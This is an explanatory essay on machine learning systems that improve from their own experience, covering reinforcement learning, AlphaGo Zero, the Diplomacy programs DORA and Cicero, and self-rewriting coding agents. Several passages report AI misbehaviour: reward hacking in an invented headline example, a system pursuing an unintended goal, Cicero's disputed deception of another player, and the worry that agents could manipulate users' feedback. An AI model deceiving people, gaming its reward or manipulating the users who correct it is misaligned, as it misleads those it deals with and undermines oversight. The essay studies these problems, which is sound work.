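# Machine learning systems that improve from their own experience, and how they come to act in politics, the economy and law beyond their designers' aims

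## What it means to learn from experience, and what makes something a social actor

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers write a procedure by which a computer program works out the rules for a task from data, rather than writing the rules themselves. People often supply that data, such as labelled photographs or e-mails already sorted into wanted and unwanted. But some systems also draw on the results of their own actions. A program makes a move and later loses the game, or places a video at the top of a page and records whether the viewer clicked, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the program so that it acts a little differently next time. The designers choose a goal and a way of learning, but they do not choose the resulting behaviour and often cannot predict it.

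Algorithms, including some that learn from experience, have been used outside the laboratory for years. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) listed algorithms that rank news, score borrowers, set prices and trade in financial markets. The customers, competitors, voters and judges who encounter these systems have to decide whether they are dealing with a company's equipment or with something that acts. Lawyers and sociologists were debating that question well before today's language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text and usually train further to follow instructions.

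### Learning from experience

The standard definition of machine learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose *Machine Learning* (1997) equates learning with improving at some task through experience. The teaching page *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives his formal version, in which a program learns from experience E if E improves its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P. His stock example is a program that learns to play draughts, where P is the share of games won and E can be games the program plays against itself. The definition does not require the program to understand the task. Since P is the only measure, a program can count as learning while it gets worse at everything P leaves out.

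Mitchell's "experience" can include a set of labelled photographs. Here, a system learns from experience in a narrower sense when it improves at a task by using the recorded results of its own earlier actions, and not only examples made by people. In *Loops, ladders and links*, a study of social media, Fourcade and Johns (2020) include the output of earlier attempts at a task among the data from which machines learn. A system that acts and records the results can discover behaviour that appears in no human example, while a system that has only human examples extrapolates from what people have already done.

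The main method for this is reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The lecture notes *Reinforcement learning* describe a loop in which the learner observes the state of its environment, acts, observes a reward, and then observes the next state. The learner is not told which action was right, so it must sometimes try actions that have not brought much reward before. The reward for a good action may also arrive only many steps later.

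A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A news site has two headlines for one article, a sober one and a teasing one, and a program that picks a headline for each visitor. The owners want readers to be well informed. They have no way to measure that, so they set the reward as the number of minutes a visitor spends on the page. The program stores one number for each headline, its preference (call them H_sober and H_tease), and turns the two into probabilities:

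P(tease) = e^(H_tease) / (e^(H_sober) + e^(H_tease))

Both preferences start at 0, so each headline has a 50 per cent chance of being shown. The average visit so far has lasted 2 minutes, which the program uses as its baseline. The first visitor sees the teasing headline and stays for 7 minutes, 5 above the baseline. The program multiplies this 5 by a step size that the designers chose, say 0.4, and by 0.5, the probability of the headline it did not show. The result is 1, so H_tease rises by 1, H_sober falls by 1, and the chance that the next visitor sees the teasing headline rises to 88 per cent. The second visitor also sees the teasing headline but leaves after 1 minute, 1 below the baseline, which stays at 2 here for simplicity. The product is now 0.4 × (−1) × 0.12, or about −0.05, so H_tease falls slightly, H_sober rises by the same amount, and the chance of the teasing headline falls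 to 87 per cent.

The study notes *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction* call this method a gradient bandit. Reward above the baseline raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers the preference for the others, while reward below it does the opposite. Over thousands of visits, chance differences between visitors average out, and the program settles on whichever headline holds people longer. Nobody told it to choose a teasing headline, and it has no record of why the first visitor stayed. That visitor may have been absorbed, may have been looking for something the headline promised and the article lacked, or may have put the phone down and done something else.

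Large systems use the same loop, but with millions or billions of weights in place of the two preferences. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training changes and that determine its behaviour.

### Where a system keeps what it has learned

An improvement has to sit somewhere, and a good deal depends on where. There are four places.

Most often, what a system learns is stored in its weights, which change during training. Developers train the system for days or months, then freeze the weights and release it. This learning happens before the public uses the system, so developers can, at least in principle, test the finished version first.

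Weights can also change during use. The *Reinforcement learning* notes mention two ways to update them as new data arrive: retraining on the whole enlarged data set, or adjusting the weights from the new data alone. After either kind of update, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

A third place is program code. An agent, in current usage, is a program that takes actions over many steps to carry out a task. It usually consists of a language model and a good deal of ordinary software around it, including the tools the model can call, the instructions it receives, and the checks on its output. An agent with permission to edit files can rewrite that software and improve its performance without changing the model's weights.

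The fourth method is note-taking, in which an agent writes down what worked in a text file and reads the file before its next attempt. Notes can change an agent's behavior a great deal. They are also the easiest of the four to inspect and undo, because a person can read or delete a text file but can't read a billion weights in any comparable sense.

Self-improvement here means any change to a system's own weights, code or stored notes that the system makes, or helps to make, and that improves its later performance. Both a revised text file and a new model can qualify.

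Most deployed language models do not change their weights while in use. A chatbot can remember a user's dog from last week because software saved a note and added it to the text that the model reads. Companies collect conversations and reactions and may train the next version on them, so experience from use can reach the weights, but only through a company decision and a new release. When someone reports that a chatbot "learned" something from the public, it helps to know which of the four places they mean, because that largely determines who could have noticed and who could have stopped it.

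### Three ways of going beyond the designers' aims

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretension to originate anything", meaning that it could do only what its makers had put into it. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because his own calculations about them had gaps. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, thinks this reply is too quick, since an event that nobody anticipated differs from one that makes people revise their understanding of the world. The designers of a learning system do specify every step of the learning loop, as Lovelace supposed, but they do not know what it will produce.

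So "beyond the designers' aims" needs some care, because people use it for at least three situations.

In one case, the system finds an unforeseen way to reach the goal it was set. Suppose the headline program also records the hour, and learns to show the sober headline in the morning and the teasing one at night. Nobody at the news site had thought of that, but the readers are content and the owners are delighted.

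Another is a high score with an unwanted result. The teasing headline keeps visitors on the page searching for something that is not there, so the minutes go up but nobody is better informed. Reward hacking is the usual term for earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It is possible because the reward is only a proxy for the task, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The mistake lies in the choice of reward, since the program increased the number it was built to increase.

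In the remaining situation, the system pursues a different goal. Suppose that the teasing headlines were also the shorter ones throughout training, and the program's weights came to favour shortness. As long as the two traits go together, nobody can tell which one the program favours. Then the owners freeze the weights, and a new editor writes long teasing headlines. The program passes them over, although they would have held readers longer, so its choices now serve neither the owners' aim nor the reward. "Goal" may be too strong a word for a headline picker's bias, but the same error could lead an agent that plans over many steps to competently pursue something that nobody set.

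People can detect a high score with an unwanted result by comparing the score with what the designers wanted. It is harder in practice to show that a system has learned a different goal, because the difference is hidden until the system meets a situation where that goal and the reward favor different actions. One bad outcome is therefore rarely enough evidence, and a bug or a malicious user can produce the same outcome without any learning.

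Sub-goals complicate this further. Van Lier and colleagues grade autonomy by how much the designers leave open. At the lower end, a system finds its own strategy for a goal that others set. Further up, it also generates its own sub-goals. At the top is open-ended learning, where a robot has only the general task of learning as much as it can and finds its own targets by following signals such as novelty or surprise. A sub-goal that no designer wrote down is still an unforeseen means as long as it serves the assigned task. It stops being a means when the system pursues it at the task's expense.

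There is also an argument for ignoring designers' intentions altogether. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, adopts the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. On that view, the purpose of the headline program is to keep people on the page, whatever its owners say. The principle is useful because mission statements may not match what a system does. But it also implies that no system can depart from its purpose, which removes the difference between success and reward hacking. It is therefore better to use "aim" for what the people who built or deployed the system wanted, as far as their documents show, and "goal" for the outcome towards which its behaviour tends.

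Finding out how these systems tend to behave takes observation. Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field for this, machine behaviour, which would study intelligent machines as "a new class of actors" much as ethologists study animals. They borrowed the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour, which concern its function, mechanism, development in the individual and evolutionary history. They argued that observation is needed because companies keep their code and data secret, and because even someone with full access to the code may be unable to predict the output, since the behaviour depends on surroundings that the algorithm is itself changing. They also complained, in 2019, that the people studying these systems were mostly the people who had built them, who usually checked whether a system met its benchmark rather than asking what else it did.

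### What makes something a social actor

Rahwan and colleagues count anything with its own patterns of behaviour as an actor. Cristianini and colleagues define an agent even more broadly, as any system whose action changes at least one variable in its environment. An agent is autonomous if its choices depend on its own internal states and its past and present interactions with that environment. By this standard a thermostat is autonomous, but an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions is not. An agent is goal-driven if its choices do better than chance at bringing about some outcome. They argue that an agent can be autonomous even though its designer normally sets the goal, just as each eel finds its own way to the Sargasso Sea even though all eels head there.

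The paper applies this to what it calls social machines, in which people and software together do a task that no single part could do alone, and an interface fixes what the people can do. In the ESP game, pairs of strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. They play for fun, and their matching words label the pictures. According to figures the paper cites, 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. YouTube's recommender works similarly. Viewers choose videos for their own reasons, the software learns from their choices, and no planner decides what will trend. On this account, the autonomous system is the whole arrangement, including the viewers.

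That account works well for deciding when a system chooses its own actions, but it does not explain why anyone would treat the system as a party to anything. Something is a social actor when others regard certain acts as its own and adjust their own behavior to how they expect it to react. Whether it is a social actor therefore depends on what those others do.

The legal theorist Gunther Teubner worked out how this comes about. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007), a lecture given in Florence, begins with a case from 1522, in which a church court at Autun, in France, summoned rats for destroying the barley crop and appointed a lawyer to defend them. The lawyer won because the court could not settle how much time the rats should have to appear. More than two hundred well-recorded animal trials took place in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Teubner is more interested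 in what such a practice is good for than in the superstition to which modern readers attribute it.

Teubner starts with someone who has to deal with a thing whose inner workings they can neither see nor calculate. They treat it as a black box, trying things out and watching the response instead of asking what is inside. Next they assume that the thing is choosing too, and that each side's choices depend on what it expects from the other, a relation sociologists call double contingency. Usually they also treat it as addressable, meaning that they can ask it a question and may get an answer. Teubner calls all three presumptions fictions. They leave the thing as opaque as before, but they replace uncertainty about what causes what inside it with uncertainty about how it will react to a given action. People handle this second kind of uncertainty every day by acting and seeing what happens. His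 example is a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue, in which the human player can get on with the game without settling whether the machine's moves are determined.

Learning strengthens the argument, because learned behaviour is opaque even to the people who built the system. Teubner singles out programs that learn from experience and modify their own instructions, since they can send messages that the person they act for never contemplated. A system does not have to be intelligent to be a social actor. In *Machine learning should increase human possibilities*, an interview with Butollo, the sociologist Elena Esposito describes algorithms as competent communication partners that do not need to be intelligent.

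In explaining what makes something an actor, Teubner follows the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom society consists of communications, not people. On Luhmann's account, an entity becomes an actor because the social system around it attributes acts to it, not because of any inner property such as a mind, a soul or empathy. Markets turn what would otherwise be bundles of contracts into firms, and territories must organise themselves as states to be heard in international politics.

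Luhmann, though, included only human beings and social systems such as organisations, because he thought that only they process meaning, while computers merely manipulate symbols. Teubner sees no compelling reason for this limit and turns to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose criteria are much looser. Latour's "actant" is anything that offers resistance and changes what others do in ways that a series of trials can detect. Fourcade and Johns, summarising this tradition, give seat belts, financial formulas and scallops as examples. Teubner finds this too broad, and suspects that only adaptable software and domesticated animals can respond well enough to keep an exchange going. Where even these fall short, people supply what is missing, forming an association that Latour calls a "hybrid". The people in it provide the speech and legal competence, and the machine steadily influences what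 they do. Teubner compares a hybrid to a company, whose managers act for the company and not for themselves.

Teubner thinks an entity can be accepted as an actor in one part of society and not in another, whereas Latour imagined a single collective that decides which candidates to admit. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, trade unions were a political force but had no legal personality, while the corporations they faced were legal persons. (A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued.) Economists of one school still regard the firm as a web of contracts between individuals, even though the law grants it constitutional rights. Similarly, a program might be an actor in the market, be property in court and have no status in parliament. In 2007 Teubner guessed that rational software agents might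 well enter some markets and perhaps the courtroom, but probably not politics. The law can also grant an entity a limited capacity to act or a partial right without granting it full personhood.

As a description of what people do, this seems to me hard to beat.

The theory is a weaker guide to whether they are right to do it. Teubner argues that personifications are more than fairy tales because they keep society in contact with real processes outside it. But the rats and the missing barley at Autun were also real, and nothing in the theory shows that the court made a mistake.

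The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit propose a test for agency in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent must have representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on those motivations in light of the representations. Organisations can pass this test. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and they may find the defendant liable only if both are true. The first judge answers yes to both questions. The second thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it, and the third thinks the defendant broke it but it was invalid. Different majorities then hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. To be consistent, the panel must adopt a view of its own on at least one question, which most of its members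 reject.

The best reason for the test is that it lets us check attributions of beliefs and goals against the facts. Others can reason with an entity that has fairly stable beliefs and goals, because it will behave intelligibly in new circumstances, but anyone who relies on an entity having them when it doesn't will eventually be let down. The test doesn't require consciousness, so a machine could pass it. Scholars still dispute whether today's systems meet a stricter test, according to van Lier and colleagues, who reserve "agent" for systems that act on goals they set themselves. Meanwhile, a trader who faces a program on the other side of the market has to respond to it without waiting for that dispute to be settled.

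The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks personifying machines does harm. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), a title she meant as a claim about tools, not people, she argued that human beings design, own and operate robots and determine their behaviour, even if only by specifying how the machines will learn. Those human beings therefore remain responsible, she argued, and treating the machine as a person draws attention away from them. The argument is strong because they have every incentive to welcome the distraction. Treating machines as tools doesn't have to mean leniency. In Teubner's survey of liability law, the lawyers who treat software as a mere tool hold its operator to a stricter standard than they apply to people who act through human agents, while some other lawyers would class a computer's mistake as an act of God for which the owner owes nothing.

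Bryson's argument offers little help to the people a system affects. A customer or a rival did not set the system's goal and cannot change it, and knowing whom to sue does not help them predict what it will do next. Teubner shares more of Bryson's worry than one might expect. He observes that animal rights protect animals from society, whereas society needs protection from electronic agents. He closes by asking whether humans can regain control of the transactions these agents run.

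Much of the disagreement eases once the questions are separated. Whether people treat a system as an actor is a matter of record. Whether it has beliefs and goals that justify the treatment is a further matter, and who ought to answer for the damage is a third, which a court can settle without deciding the other two. Four questions keep them apart in any particular case:

1. What did the people who built or deployed the system want it to do, as far as their documents show?
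2. What experience did it learn from, what number or signal counted as success, and where did the improvement end up: in weights, code or notes?
3. What did it do beyond the aim, and was that an unforeseen means, a high score with an unwanted result, or pursuit of a different goal?
4. Who treated it as an actor (a market, a court, a government, its users), and what did they do differently because of it?

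## Learning by playing oneself: AlphaGo Zero and the game of Diplomacy

Board games are the easiest place to apply those questions, because the rules settle who has won. The designers of a Go program want it to win, so they don't need a substitute measure such as minutes spent on a page. The best-known game programs learned through self-play, in which a program generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. Self-play worked very well in Go. In Diplomacy, where a player needs allies to make progress, it produced a program that played well with its own copies but fit in badly with players who had other habits.

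### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its engineers had first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then let it improve by playing against itself. They trained its successor, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that human knowledge can be too expensive or unavailable, and they hoped that a method that did without it would carry over to problems such as protein folding.

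Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a neural network combined with a search procedure. The network receives the current board position and the seven before it, and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, used as a proposal for the next move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

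Before each move, the program runs 1,600 look-aheads in about 0.4 seconds. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves, at every step choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value estimate from earlier look-aheads that went through that move. U is a bonus that grows with p, the probability the network gave the move, and shrinks each time the search tries it. When a look-ahead reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program adds that estimate to the average for every move that led there. At the end, the program calculates π, the share of look-aheads that went through each available move. A move with a high p that keeps leading to bad positions gets few visits, so π is usually a better guide than p.

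The program picks its move according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules give a winner. It stores each position together with its π and with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then changes the weights, θ, so as to reduce a number known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the estimate. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With v = 0.9, it would be 0.01.

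The middle term compares the network's proposal with the result of the search. It multiplies the search's share for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gave them 30 and 70 per cent while the search ended at 80 and 20. The term is then about 1.03, and it reaches its lowest value, 0.50, when the network also gives 80 and 20. Over many positions, the network learns to propose immediately what the search took 1,600 look-aheads to find.

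The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c, which DeepMind set at 0.0001. It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent the network from fitting mainly the quirks of the stored games.

A better network improves the next search, which in turn gives the network a better target. To keep the network from getting worse, the engineers required each new version to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best before it could take over producing the training games. They also mixed random noise into the proposals at the start of each search, so that even moves with a low p were tried.

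### What it found

The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, which beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

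Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. On a collection of professional games, it predicted the move correctly 54 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Yet AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

Its openings also drifted away from human play. AlphaGo Zero discovered on its own several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals know. About 47 hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was an invasion at the 3-3 point, which professionals also use. It later favoured a previously unknown variation. Human beginners soon encounter the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

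The designers set the goal but did not foresee any of these ways of reaching it. Go players then learned from the machines. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero, a later program that also plays chess, changed how people play both chess and Go.

The claim "without human knowledge" needs some qualification. DeepMind gave the program the exact rules, so it could compute the result of any move and score any finished game. Few problems outside games come with a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. The design also assumed a grid that looks the same when rotated or reflected. Much of the program's strength came from search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time.

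### Why a copy is a good enough opponent in Go

Go is a two-player, zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. In such a game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. When both play such strategies, neither can do better by changing alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose among the three signs at random with equal probability. It breaks even on average, whether the opponent is a champion, uses the same strategy, or always plays rock.

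A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and a strategy from one is just as safe against a strategy from another. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play reaches, or that the program has never played against a human. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), conclude that self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough network.

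The guarantee does not hold when players must cooperate. Suppose that two allies must each choose to attack in the north or in the south, and that the attack succeeds only if they choose the same. "Both north" and "both south" are equilibria, but the attack fails if one ally follows the first and the other follows the second. A program that happens to settle on the north early in training will always succeed with copies of itself, but will fail with any partner who has learned to go south. More self-play can't correct this, because the program never plays with such a partner.

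Seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed prize. But with more than two players, some can gain together at another's expense, and the guarantee holds only for games that are both two-player and zero-sum. Self-play may still succeed in other games, as it did in six-player poker, where the rules forbid partnerships.

### DORA: strong alone, awkward in company

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins outright by holding 18. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, but the support counts only if it names the exact move the attacking unit makes. Players normally negotiate before each turn. In the "no-press" version they may not talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

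Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA at Facebook AI Research without human games. Its training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but because Diplomacy's players move at the same time, DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium for the current turn instead of using tree search. Training then moves the networks towards that equilibrium. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to list, so a network proposes 50 candidates for each player. The program repeatedly plays the candidates against one another, shifting probability towards those that would have done better than what it chose. It then takes a good candidate, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and keeps the altered version if it does better against the current equilibrium. Drawing whole combinations at random instead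 helped little, because almost all of them are useless.

The team first tried a two-player version, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which players consider much harder to play. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

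The team then trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed version of DORA, and that opponent won 90.5 per cent of the time. A program can be better than the best people and still be far from unbeatable. The guarantee for two-player games applies to an idealised method that tries every move in every position without limit, and DORA only approximates that method.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another. Players share the points of a drawn game in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each. SearchBot, an earlier program, was trained on human games and also looks ahead. The team first trained the networks of the "human start" program on human games, then improved them by self-play.

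| One player | Among six copies of | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA offer the most informative comparison, because they differ only in their random starting point. If one had simply been weaker, the other should have scored above an equal share of 14.3 per cent when playing among its copies. Neither did, which suggests that each run had settled on its own conventions. However, a lone outsider does not always lose to six players who know each other's habits, since the program with a human start scored more than twice an equal share among six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best version of that program by leaving its human-trained move proposals unchanged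 during self-play and by stopping early.

DORA had some success against other kinds of programs. Playing against six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play, it scored 22.8 per cent, though SearchBot scored 49.4 per cent against the same opponents. All these "human-like" opponents were programs, so the experiment directly shows only that DORA fitted poorly with conventions learned from human games, not with people.

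### Cicero: learning to play with people

Cicero, which the same laboratory (by then part of Meta) presented in 2022, plays the full game, including negotiation. Its training started with 125,261 games people had played online, about 40,000 of which included messages, nearly 13 million in total. It still learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from how humans play. The penalty somewhat limits its freedom to discover new strategies but keeps its play understandable to human allies.

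Before each turn, a planning module uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what every other player will do, and chooses Cicero's own moves. For the player Cicero is writing to, it also picks a move that would benefit Cicero and that the player is likely to accept. These moves, together called the "intent", go to a language model, which writes a message to fit them, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would reveal too much. The module recalculates the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.

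Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games in an online league, where it sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The other players made agreements with it and planned around what they expected it to do, so in that narrow setting it was a social actor. But they were dealing with an anonymous account, so their behaviour is little evidence of how people treat an ally they know is a machine.

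Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived the other players. Bakhtin and colleagues had tied each message to the moves that Cicero planned to play that turn, which they said maximised its honesty. In tests, experts judged about 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues nevertheless used Cicero as a leading example in *AI Deception* (2024), a survey of systems that mislead people. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then assured England that it would defend that sea. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the assurance, because the agreement with Germany came first.

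Cicero's design suggests how both accounts could be true. The planner chose only the moves for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitates human players, so an assurance about the future could reflect what people usually promise rather than what Cicero would do. Nothing made Cicero keep an earlier promise once the planner found a better move. England would have been misled either way, and whether to call that lying depends on whether a lie requires an intention to mislead. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so breaking a promise did not cheat the reward. The designers built honesty into the message-writing as a second aim but left it out of the score.

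In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and human players. They found that Cicero won through tactics, while its attempts at persuasion and deception remained weak. This makes its league results somewhat weaker evidence of skill in negotiation.

### Back to learning from experience

Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, place these results in a past "era of simulation". In their account, programs of that era mastered closed problems with exact rewards but could not cope with open-ended ones. Language models trained on human text then handled a wider range of tasks, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" to combine this breadth with the ability to discover.

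They think developers in mathematics, programming and science have used up or soon will use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that imitation can't yield a theorem nobody has proved. In their view, further progress needs data that gets better as the learner does, which self-play supplied in Go. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step.

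Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over months or years instead of one conversation at a time, to act through computers and instruments as well as text, and to reason in ways that need not imitate human thought. The most important change is that agents would be rewarded for the measured consequences of their actions. At present, human raters often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and an agent can't get credit for an idea that the rater fails to appreciate. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the reward for a cake recipe, for example, would depend on whether the people who ate the cake liked it.

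But a measured consequence can still be a poor guide to what people want. Their list of possible signals includes profit, visits and likes, the sort of numbers that made the teasing headline win. They propose a second loop, in which users' feedback adjusts what the reward counts. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and change if the user is unhappy with the result. They concede that this can't guarantee a perfect match. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent can also raise its users' approval by manipulating them. The second loop corrects errors only if users notice them and the agent doesn't influence what they report.

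A different objection is that reinforcement learning may not lead models to discover new solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the original models solved more when allowed many tries. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The finding concerns the models and training methods of early 2025, and AlphaGo Zero shows that it does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

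An agent that learns among people encounters their conventions, which DORA never did, so DORA's failure at Diplomacy is no argument against learning from the real world. It does show that an agent's experience has to include the people it will deal with, and nobody can run 29 million trials on patients or pupils. Silver and Sutton welcome the slowness of physical experience because it might limit how fast AI can improve itself, but it must also slow the progress they predict. They also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning in non-human terms may be harder to interpret.

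Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, says the company reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round.

Machines can now also learn the learning rule itself. People wrote AlphaGo Zero's loss function, and the program learned only how to play. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced the formula with a second neural network, which computes the loss and starts out random. Many agents then trained at once using this shared rule, each in its own environment. The researchers' software estimated how well the agents performed and adjusted the second network in the direction that would have improved their performance. Repeating this steadily strengthened the rule, which could then train new agents.

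They discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. It also performed well in environments that had played no part in its discovery, which is better evidence of its generality than a good score on those games. Adding more varied environments to the discovery process produced a stronger version, Disco103. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these tracked upcoming events such as large rewards. Oh's *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had found that a rule learned in toy environments could also work on Atari games, though it performed more modestly.

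People still chose the environments and the scores that counted as success, and the tests took place in simulators, where failure does little harm. The loss is also harder to inspect than AlphaGo Zero's formula, because it is now encoded in a network's weights. Comparing ways of learning such rules therefore involves more than measuring performance. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also considers how interpretable the rules are and how much data and training time it takes to find them.

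## Programs that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI-assisted AI research

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite every part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself. It was a mathematical design in which the machine may change its code only after proving that the change is useful.

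### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts from a computer that runs two programs. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary reinforcement learning method. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms, statements it may take as given, about its hardware, its own initial code, its rewards and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. Its goal is to maximise a utility function:

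u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed from the present moment to T

This is the machine's expected total reward, r, from now until the end of its lifetime, T, given its own state, s, and the state of its environment, Env. The symbol μ stands for the possibly unknown probabilities of the environment's responses to the machine's actions.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would include continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

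A program that changes its code only when it can prove the change is an improvement will miss many improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the program would have to pass over some real improvements. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find, and useful changes to modern software can rarely be proved beneficial at all. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which ought to help a coding program but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. The paper concludes that proof is impossible in practice and that it is better to make the change and see whether it helps.

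### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, works on coding agents. It begins with a single agent, in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats a cycle:

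1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest children face another 140.
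5. Any child that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random. Each agent gets a weight that depends on its score, α, and on the number of working children it already has, n:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

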